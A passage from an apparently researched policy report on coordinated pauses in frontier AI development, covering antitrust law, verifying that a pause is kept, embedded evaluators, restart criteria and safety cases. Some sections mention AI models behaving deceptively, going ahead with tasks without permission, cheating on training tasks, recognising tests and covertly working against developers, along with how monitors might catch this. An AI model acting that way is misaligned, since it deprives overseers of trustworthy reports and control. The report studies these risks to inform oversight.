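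The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and opened a joint inquiry into replacing them in February 2026. Several organisations asked for clarity on how antitrust law applies to AI safety work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) requested guidance specifically on safety and security collaboration. The Mercatus Center wanted courts and agencies to apply the rule of reason to coordination on safety testing, with safe harbours where appropriate. The International Center for Law & Economics cited a 2025 joint evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic as an example of this uncertainty, since it covered only models that were already public.

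Comments closed in May, and aicentral reported in July that the agencies had not issued a replacement. By October, according to Mondaq, the Justice Department was considering updated guidance. One model for such guidance is the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats. That statement does not settle whether companies can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

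To help with a coordinated pause, the guidance would have to specify when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to such a pause. It might require an independent trigger, a time limit and a way for each developer to restart once its model passes. Private plaintiffs could still sue, and a new administration could change the guidance.

Developers can also use the Justice Department's business review procedure to ask how the department would respond to a specific plan. Just Security points out that this often takes months, which is too slow when collaboration is urgent. The delay would matter less for a planned pause, because developers could submit the whole scheme before any model fails an evaluation.

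A statutory safe harbour would be stronger, because it would bind the courts as well. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge many joint research contracts under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the government, the Act also limits damages to the actual loss, which in the earlier example would be $300 million instead of $900 million. But it does not cover agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead proposes an exception for pauses linked to specific safety triggers, agreed through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

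Other proposals mainly protect the exchange of information. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In September, Bloomberg reported that Congress had added it to the annual defence bill. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would also cover "assistance" in reducing the risks of frontier models. Either could protect A if it warned B and C, but neither clearly protects an agreement that B and C will stop.

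Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a way to coordinate a pause without a new law. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies when there may be a direct threat to national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that act within an approved agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first consult the FTC's chairman and find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government must also supervise the agreement.

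In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more supplies to hospitals, whereas a pause would reduce what companies produce. The government would have to argue that holding back a dangerous model protects the country. That argument is plausible for a model that can attack power stations. The main obstacle in 2026 is that President Trump has rejected a slowdown. Companies could also decline to join.

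Informal approval from the White House would not protect an agreement to pause from antitrust law. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord on self-regulation with the leading AI companies, but Legal 500 notes that it gives them no immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their plan to support prices. The Supreme Court held that the officials' tacit approval did not make the plan legal.

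Felstead considers a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term.

### Article 101 in the European Union

An American exemption would not protect developers from European competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit production or technical development. A concerted practice can fall short of an agreement, so companies that exchange plans and then act on them may be liable without promising anything.

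The European Commission has applied this rule to research as well as sales. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. A pause has a very different purpose, but it would also limit technical development.

Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. A short pause limited to models with a proven danger might meet the first three, if regulators accept greater safety as progress that benefits consumers. The fourth is harder to meet because competition during a pause decreases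 as more of the leading developers join.

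## Checking that a pause is kept

When the mutual auditor in the earlier example tells developers A, B and C to pause, it also has to find out whether they tested their models as promised, whether the models in use are the ones that passed, and whether the paused work has stopped. The last is the hardest to check because some AI research needs very little computing power.

Most of the detailed work on verifying a pause concerns treaties between countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how feasible various methods are and how long they would take to develop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check a ban on AI research. Both papers consider cheating by governments with great skill and resources, so their conclusions may be too pessimistic about checking a private company.

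### Was the model tested as promised?

Developers can report their own results, but Scher and Thiergart think this alone provides very little confidence. An auditor can increase confidence by repeating some of the tests. If a developer reports 100 results and has falsified five, repeating 20 of the tests at random gives a 68% chance of checking at least one of the false results. Repeating 45 gives a 95% chance. The auditor needs the same model and settings, and must allow for random variation because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

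During a test, the developer wants to protect its model's weights, and the auditor wants to keep its questions secret. A trusted execution environment could protect both. It is a sealed area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and prevents either side from copying the other's data. In 2024, Nvidia's version for its H100 chips worked on only one chip at a time, but a frontier model needs more than one. Until the technology improves, an inspector can sit with the developer's staff and watch the tests.

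These checks don't help if testing happens too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A promise to test therefore has to specify which stages of development it covers, and the auditor needs a list of every model, including those that never leave the company.

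Checking how hard the testers tried is more difficult. Scher and Thiergart suspect that, for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that a test brought out everything the model can do. Documents and interviews can at least show how the developer reached its conclusion. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it used unpublished internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees.

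A developer can also run its tests and draw the wrong conclusion from them. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed it.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

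The most exact way to match two models is to compare their hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing a single weight produces a completely different one. The auditor records the hash of the model it tests and later compares it with the hash of the model customers are using. If they match, the weights are the same. The hash does not reveal the weights, so the developer can share it safely.

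But a developer that calculates the hash itself could report the old one while running a different model. To prevent this, the chip running the model would have to calculate the hash in a sealed environment and sign it with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart rated this moderately feasible, with one to four years of development, but were unsure whether existing chips could be made secure enough. The hash should also cover the code that runs the model, since new tools or instructions can make the same weights more capable.

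Updates are a bigger practical problem. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Even a harmless correction changes the hash, and a mismatch doesn't show whether the change was large or small. An auditor could use a secure log of every change to confirm that the new model is the tested one with a few alterations. But a small alteration can matter a great deal if it removes the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so the auditor would probably have to repeat a short set of tests after every update and the full set after larger ones.

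An auditor without access to the weights can put a secret set of questions to the model through the public service and compare the results with those of the original test. Suppose the tested model got 60% of 400 questions right. Chance would rarely move a second score by more than seven percentage points, so a score of 70% would suggest a different model. A rise of two points could easily be chance, and the auditor would need more than 9,000 questions to detect a change that small reliably.

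The developer could also cheat by recognising the auditor's account and sending the auditor's questions to the tested model, so the auditor should use ordinary customer accounts. The auditor has to replace the questions regularly, because the developer can find them in its logs. The method doesn't work for models that only the developer's staff can use.

Even a perfect match covers only the copies the auditor knows about. Scher and Thiergart consider the most promising solution to be keeping the weights in a few closely monitored data centres, with security strong enough to stop even the developer from moving them.

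### Has the paused work stopped?

Large training runs are the easiest work to check because they need thousands of chips for weeks. A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so it would notice if a developer rented 20,000 more during a pause. It wouldn't necessarily know what the developer was using them for, and it couldn't see the developer's own data centres or its accounts with other providers.

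The auditor can add up the chip time it has verified and see whether enough is left for a banned run. Suppose C has 50,000 chips, which gives it 36 million chip-hours over 30 days, and the auditor confirms that 33 million were used to serve customers. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is realistic for an H100, the other 3 million chip-hours are enough for about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly what DeepSeek-R1 took to train, but only about 1% of the 4 × 10²⁶ assumed earlier for A's failed model. The accounts would therefore rule out another run on the scale of A's, but not a smaller one.

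C could also hide work inside jobs it has declared. Training runs often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations without repeats may take 1.5 × 10²⁵ with them. If C claimed to be repeating calculations but used a method that avoided this, it could use the other 5 × 10²⁴ operations for undeclared work.

A pause is harder to check because some work continues during it. B can still sell models that are not similar to A's, and A has to do some training to make its failed model safer. One way to allow normal use while blocking large training runs is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links within the group but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough to send text to customers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during training.

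This check works best for pre-training. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. That is a serious gap, because reinforcement learning was a large part of what OpenAI paused in 2026.

The estimates in the last column are from Scher and Thiergart and date from 2024.

| Method | What it can detect or prevent | What it misses | Feasibility and development time |
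|---|---|---|---|
| Records of chip use | Large amounts of unexplained computing | Small experiments, undeclared chips, false descriptions of the work | High, under a year |
| Adding up verified chip time | A large run on declared chips | Small runs, work hidden inside declared jobs | Medium, under a year |
| Repeating parts of declared jobs | False descriptions of the work | Undeclared chips | Medium, one to five years |
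| Limits on links between chips | Large training runs | Small experiments, training methods that need little communication | High, under a year |
| Inspecting data centres | Missing or extra chips, and banned training if inspectors can read the code | Data centres that inspectors don't know about | Possible immediately, given access |
| Staff interviews | Plans and projects of any size | Lies, and projects the interviewees don't know about | High, under a year |
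| Whistleblowing | Projects of any size, including secret ones | Anything that staff are afraid or unwilling to report | High, under a year |

Giving inspectors access can often make up for missing technology. If they can read the code on C's chips, they don't need a special chip to report what that code does. C may object to showing them the code, but this approach doesn't require new technology.

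### Research that needs few chips

Algorithmic research is much easier to hide. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the innovations used in the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, or around 10²¹ operations in total. At the rate assumed above, eight chips would do that in less than four days. Eight chips are 0.016% of C's 50,000, too small a share for any plausible system of accounts to detect.

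Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. This is somewhat reassuring, because researchers need more computing power to find out which ideas scale, and its use is easier to detect. But C could still end a pause with a long list of ideas to try, which might produce the sudden leap that Alaga and Schuett fear.

Scher suggests checking the code of training runs on monitored chips for new methods. To check a pause, an auditor could compare C's training code from before the pause with the code it wants to use afterwards. The comparison would not detect research during the pause, but it could stop C from benefiting from that research immediately after the pause. C might reply that it had the idea before the pause, so the auditor would need a dated record of C's plans and code.

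AI systems could do much of this reviewing. They could read a developer's code and experiment logs and report only that a particular file breaks the rules, without showing an inspector how the code works. Scher considers automated review one of the best ways to monitor companies that have declared themselves. It is hard to make sure that the AI reviewer sees all the code and that nobody has tricked it.

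For now, auditors would have to rely mainly on people. Scher thinks that whistleblowing, interviews and signed statements from employees would be straightforward to introduce, while methods for checking what chips are doing need much more development. Five or more employees from different divisions might each sign a statement that no banned research is under way. These statements are cheap, but a determined and competent cheat could get around them.

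Whistleblowing is more likely when more people know the secret. If 200 people know that a developer is breaking a pause and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 87%. If only ten people know, the chance is 10%. Automated research could therefore make cheating much less likely to be reported, since AI agents could do the work of most of those 200 people.

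Rewards and protection can make people more willing to report. Scher cites as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. AI company employees may currently see more reason to keep quiet. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He thinks the firings may discourage others from talking to outsiders, whether or not they were justified.

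Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. They matter less for a pause of a few weeks, because a company could hardly build one in that time. It would more likely rent chips abroad under another name.

### What embedded evaluators can see

An embedded evaluator could combine several of these methods by reading documents, looking at training runs and talking to staff. Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access in September, but by December they had kept those promises to very different degrees.

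Six METR employees now work at Anthropic, with office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details when there is a strong enough reason. Without them, METR could not use architecture to judge whether Anthropic's models were similar to a rival's model that had failed an evaluation.

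Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish anything. If Anthropic's model failed a biology test, the evaluator best qualified to explain the result might therefore need Anthropic's permission.

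OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research has a team of six there for four months, Transluce has a six-week engagement, and Goodfire is helping OpenAI's own researchers study what happens inside its models. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. So nobody in the programme has the job of checking that a pause is kept.

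The limits on talking to staff would also make it harder to check that a pause is kept. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet.

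Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that a supposedly paused training run is still going. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the findings. An alert reader might guess that the run had continued, but rivals would need clearer evidence before they stopped trusting the pause.

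Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if a developer has broken a pause, its rivals need to know within days, so an auditor would need a separate, faster way to warn them.

Short visits are not enough to check a pause either. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

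### Who employs the evaluators, and what they can order

Evaluators work for their own organisations, but developers choose which organisations get access. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the team, according to Mother Jones. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The relationship can become close, as when OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

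None of the published terms lets evaluators order a stop. They can only report what they find. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can make the bank change course. The inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 also work for the regulator, not the plant.

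Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. Reporting would have more effect within a coordinated pause, because rivals could respond to a report that a developer had cheated. But they would most likely respond by restarting their own work, which would end the pause without stopping the developer that cheated.

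### Trade secrets and security

Developers object that outsiders could leak their methods to competitors or give spies another way into the company. The worry is reasonable, particularly about a mutual auditor that works inside several rival companies. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Some disputes are unavoidable because the same fact can be both commercially valuable and essential for judging a risk.

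Some safeguards make a leak less likely, although they cannot make people forget a useful method they have learned. Anthropic's METR team works separately from METR's other researchers, and even those who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its material. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

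The objection is weaker for checking a pause than for assessing a model's risks. To confirm that C has not started training, an auditor needs to know how C is using its chips, but usually not why its models work so well. Hashes and totals of chip time reveal very little. Repeating part of a training run is much more sensitive, because the auditor needs the data, the settings and saved copies of the model. It would make sense for auditors to start with the least intrusive checks and ask for more only if they find a discrepancy.

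Some forms of monitoring also threaten the people who work for a developer. Scher's list includes lie detectors, sting operations and software that tracks employees' devices, and he warns that bad actors could misuse them for surveillance or political repression. These methods seem out of proportion for a pause of a few weeks agreed between companies.

### When a developer breaks the pause

A contract can penalize a developer for breaking a pause, and as calculated earlier, the penalty can be smaller if cheating is easier to detect. But the developer may still decide to break the pause and pay. If it values a three-month lead at $5 billion and the penalty is $2 billion, it expects to gain $3 billion even if the auditor is certain to catch it. It could also overestimate the value of the lead, or believe that losing the race would ruin it whatever the penalty.

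Collecting the money is also a problem, because a developer could dispute the test result for years, and courts will generally not enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law. Developers could pay a deposit to a third party before any model fails, so that nobody has to sue for it later. A developer that cheated would still lose no more than its deposit.

Cutting off a developer's cloud services would directly stop the work, unlike a fine. It would work best against a company that rents nearly all its chips, and would be nearly useless against one that owns its data centres. It could also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong. A provider could avoid this by withdrawing only the capacity used for training, or by slowing the links between groups of chips so that the developer could serve customers but not train a large model.

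Cloud providers may not want to do either. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and develop AI models, so they could lose a major customer or face accusations of sabotaging a competitor. They would find it easier to justify suspending a customer's training if their contracts required it when an independent auditor reported a breach.

Reputational penalties take no resources to impose, but they work only if the public learns of a breach and cares about it. The dispute over embedded evaluators is a small test. Critics immediately said that OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise, but by the end of November this had not led OpenAI to drop the main restrictions. A developer that expected to gain billions from breaking a pause would probably tolerate much harsher criticism.

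Penalties for individuals would be harder to treat as a business expense. Scher points to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which the chief executives and finance chiefs of American public companies must personally certify financial reports and can face criminal charges for false statements. An executive who had to certify each month that the company was keeping a pause could not simply use its money to avoid prison. This would require a law, because developers cannot create criminal penalties by contract.

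## Investigating the model and restarting work

A pause gives a developer time to contain a dangerous model, find out why it failed its tests, make it safer and test it again. Alaga and Schuett call the danger threshold and the safety threshold "essentially two sides of the same coin". But restarting work calls for stronger evidence of safety than a model would ordinarily need to pass, because testers already have reason to think this one is dangerous.

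### Containing the model and finding the cause

In the earlier example, developer A would first move its failed model to computers with no internet connection and limit which staff can access the weights. It should also protect the records of what the model did, since a model that can hack might be able to erase them. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storage that nobody can overwrite.

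Investigators then look for the cause. They can retrain the model without one suspected ingredient and see whether the problem disappears, a method researchers call ablation. They can also put the model back in the same situation many times and see how often it misbehaves. OpenAI's guidelines for investigating serious incidents include both methods, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*.

Rare misbehavior takes many runs to study. If a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 runs, investigators need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once. After a repair, 3,000 runs without misbehavior would show only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000.

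The cause of the problem determines how much work the developer has to redo. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved in September, was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI hoped to keep the base model and do further reinforcement learning on it. This approach is much cheaper than starting again, but it would not help if the problem came from pre-training. Developer A, whose model learned virology from its pre-training data, might have to repeat pre-training, the most expensive stage.

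A does most of this work itself and has an incentive to settle on a cause that is easy to fix. The auditor should therefore repeat the experiment that supposedly identified the cause before anyone relies on the result.

### Removing an ability or guarding it

A developer can make a failed model acceptable either by removing the dangerous ability or by keeping it behind safeguards. Retraining without the virology papers is an attempt to remove the ability. Teaching the model to refuse dangerous questions, filtering its answers and restricting who can use it are safeguards, because they leave the ability in place.

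Removing a dangerous ability from a model protects people even if somebody steals the weights, and it is the only option if the developer wants to publish them. But the model may relearn the ability from other documents, and some dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. For example, a model that can find and repair security flaws can probably also find flaws to exploit.

Safeguards such as filters are quicker to add and leave the model's useful abilities intact, but the model will still fail the original capability test whenever testers switch the filters off. The decision to restart therefore has to depend on a test of the safeguards instead, including the security around the weights.

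*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes what such a test could look like. In a 2025 study by Zou and colleagues, testers with good incentives had a fixed amount of time to get harmful answers from a protected system. None succeeded on all ten test cases in 3,000 total hours. When the researchers opened the challenge to anyone, several people found methods that worked on all ten within five days. Restarting based on the closed test alone would have been a mistake, and even the open challenge was small compared with the use a popular model gets.

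### Why the model should face harder tests

Alaga and Schuett suggest making the safety threshold stricter than the danger threshold, so that restarting is harder than avoiding the pause would have been. If a model fails a biology test by scoring above 60%, for example, its developer might have to bring the score below 40% before restarting work. With a single threshold of 60%, the developer could pause at a score of 61% and restart at 59% even though the model's ability had not changed.

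A later pass also doesn't cancel the evidence from the failed test. The test described earlier fails 2% of safe models and misses 17% of dangerous ones. If one model in 120 is dangerous, as before, a model that passes the first time has about a 0.15% chance of being dangerous. A model that fails has a 26% chance, and if it then passes an equally good test without any repairs, the chance is still almost 6%. It takes three independent passes to bring the chance down to about 0.2%, close to that of a model that never failed.

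Three passes on the same test would not be independent. The developer has seen what the model got wrong and may have trained it on similar questions, so a better score might show only that the model has learned the test.

Unlimited attempts are another problem. If A submits five revised models that are all still dangerous, and each has a 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 61% (1 − 0.83⁵). The auditor should therefore count failed attempts and demand more evidence after each one.

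OpenAI's experience shows why the tests have to change. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model built for long tasks failed during internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. This was a sensible way to restart, though tests built from known failures may still miss new ones.

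### Who should decide that the pause is over

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model best and can act immediately | Loses money for as long as the pause lasts |
| A vote of developers | Rivals have the expertise to spot weak evidence | Rivals have their own commercial interest in the result |
| A mutual auditor | Can apply one standard to every company | Depends on the developers for access and cooperation |
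| A regulator | Can enforce its decision and answers to the public | May be slow, short of expertise or under political pressure |

In 2026, developers normally certified their own models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company's leadership makes the decision and a board committee oversees it. This may work well when leadership is cautious, but rivals waiting for a signal to restart have to trust a competitor's judgement of its own model.

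The problems with a vote depend on what the developers are deciding. If developers A, B and C vote on one restart date for everybody, B and C can outvote A and restart before A has finished its repairs. If they vote separately on whether A can restart work on its model, B and C gain by keeping A out of the market. Requiring unanimity would let any one of them prolong the pause. Any such vote also carries the antitrust risks described earlier.

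An auditor seems the best choice to decide when work can restart in a scheme without legal backing. Alaga and Schuett expect whoever decides to need discretion, since each case involves technical, social and organisational factors and some uncertainty will remain. But an auditor can be blamed for a disaster after a restart, while hardly anyone would blame it for the benefits lost by waiting another month. It may therefore be too slow to approve a restart, just as a developer may be too quick.

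### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

Whoever decides whether work can restart needs more than test scores. A safety case puts the evidence into an argument that someone else can check. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters in a pause, because an argument that A can safely resume training on isolated computers doesn't show that A can safely sell the model.

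The argument usually breaks one broad claim into smaller ones. As Mowshowitz reports, Apollo Research is assessing four claims at OpenAI about whether models could covertly work against their developers:

- Training did not encourage models to do this.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims depend on one another. If monitors cannot detect the reasoning, the absence of recorded attempts is much weaker evidence that none took place.

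On 28 September 2026, during its second training pause, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says this documentation would ideally amount to a full safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complexity.

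The documentation would cover three layers of protection, the first of which is alignment training. Developers would have people and AI agents check the training data, and would fix tasks in which a model can earn a high score by cheating. They would also track whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and set the levels of test recognition that would block further work. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.

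Developers would test containment by repeatedly attacking their own isolated environments, using versions of the model taken from the training run. They would also need a monitoring system that catches known kinds of misbehavior and alerts the staff on call. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

According to 卜, someone from another team would then look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent report, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. The leader in charge of the run would be held responsible for the safety case in performance reviews. Auditors would have enough access to check the argument. A newly discovered flaw that might invalidate it would trigger a plan to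 pause every affected run.

The individual vetoes improve on a group decision by leadership, because one doubtful reviewer can stop the run. But all the named reviewers work for OpenAI. Mowshowitz would extend vetoes to the board and technical staff. He also worries about safety cases that work by listing known risks, and wants a blocked or abandoned attempt at misbehavior to count as an incident.

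The dissent report works only if employees feel free to dissent. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, write that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The three are hardly neutral, but their claim matters because an auditor would learn little from a dissent report by someone worried about being fired.

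The proposal also covers only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release. OpenAI was still putting the proposal into practice when it restarted training three days later. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

### What a pause of weeks can buy

A few weeks are enough to isolate a model, repair known security flaws, add filters and run new tests, but probably not to write a thorough safety case from scratch. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's analysis of whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work. The resulting 60-page report covered nine routes to catastrophic harm and drew on information from hundreds of people. It took six months to produce, more than four times as long as a six-week pause.

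Later safety cases should be faster to write, since developers can reuse much of the argument and prepare it before a model fails an evaluation. A new dangerous ability could still invalidate the reused parts. Short pauses would therefore be most useful to developers that had kept their safety case up to date.

Automated research might also help. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, with 28 human researchers for comparison, automated researchers mitigated all ten of their target alignment failures. This is encouraging, but even a true success rate of 74% on such problems would give a 5% chance of ten successes in a row. The experiment also started with known failures, so it did not test the search for hidden ones, and mitigating a failure need not eliminate it. Success with alignment failures also does not show that the same methods could remove a dangerous ability.

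A coordinated pause could also rule out the best automated researchers, since they may be models similar to the one that failed. Developers would then have to use older models or make an exception for closely monitored safety work.

### Progress during the pause

Some safety work also makes models more capable. This is probably true of OpenAI's plan to repair tasks that reward cheating, since a model that can't cheat has to learn the skill. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting how much capability safety work may add during a pause, in addition to restricting data and computing power. The auditor could test the model's general abilities at the start and end of the pause, and treat a large gain as a reason for more tests.

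The longer developers have been storing up better methods, the bigger the leap that could follow a pause. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, methods would improve by about 14% in six weeks and 73% in six months. After five years, the same computing power would achieve what once took 243 times as much.

The danger after a pause is that nobody would have seen the intermediate models, which might have given an early warning, even if the developer's next model is no more capable than the one it would have built without stopping. A gradual restart would reduce this risk. If A had planned a run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations before a six-month pause, it could restart with one of about 2.3 × 10²⁶. Methods improved during the pause should make the resulting model about as capable as the one first planned, and A could test it before going further. A sudden breakthrough in methods would make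 this calculation wrong, but additional chips would not.

### Pauses that last too long or end too soon

A pause could go on indefinitely if nobody has said what would end it. The auditor could prevent this by listing the missing evidence within the first few days and reviewing the case on fixed dates. An automatic restart on a set date would be a mistake, because A could wait instead of repairing its model.

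Commercial pressure encourages developers to restart work quickly. In People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, says the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Its pauses in 2026 support that reply, but they were too short to show much about how it would behave after six months without a new product.

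Investors might threaten to withdraw their money from a paused developer. Alaga and Schuett think developers can overcome this threat if the leaders pause together, since investors would then have to keep funding them or fund less capable companies. That seems plausible for a short pause, but investors can also move their money out of AI.

### Ending a limit that lasts for years

Governments face a similar problem with long-term limits on AI, such as the cap on training compute that Scher and colleagues proposed. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. The treaties mainly set out how a single country can leave. For AI, Finke recommends raising the cap in steps as countries meet agreed conditions, so they don't have to decide all at once that AI is safe.

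The table gives Finke's grades for several possible conditions. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real danger, and sovereignty is how much freedom countries keep.

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events lead a country to withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
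| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Countries have created a joint AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have improved enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed period is simple, but developers could spend it preparing to expand on the day it ends. The medium grade for the accuracy of an incident-free record seems generous, because safe use of today's models is weak evidence about the safety of the more powerful ones that a higher cap would allow. Somebody could also cause an incident on purpose to keep the limit in place.

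Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing an agreement, but it has no agreed definition. Finke would therefore start with a five-year agreement and a new organisation to propose the conditions. If countries could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a country could leave with four months' notice, which is roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. This exit provision is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up.

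The arrangement is weakest when countries disagree. If extending the limit requires every country's consent, a country that wants it to end can refuse both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests that moving to the next phase could require only the consent of a chosen group of countries. The same rule could apply to extensions, though a major power left out of that group might withdraw.

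OpenAI's leaders have suggested a stepwise limit for companies too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that developers would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before each new level of capability, and that the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. The main condition for the first level would be that people can still monitor what the models are doing.

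OpenAI would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make its models considerably more capable through reinforcement learning without reaching the next level, unless the other tests that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity detected the change. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published.

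## Gates imposed by law

In the legal version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a developer must hire an outside auditor, pause when its model fails a test, and notify a regulator, which then alerts other developers. None of the main laws in Europe or the United States does all of this. European law comes closest, because the European Commission can have a dangerous model taken off the market. American state laws mostly require developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them.

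### What the laws require

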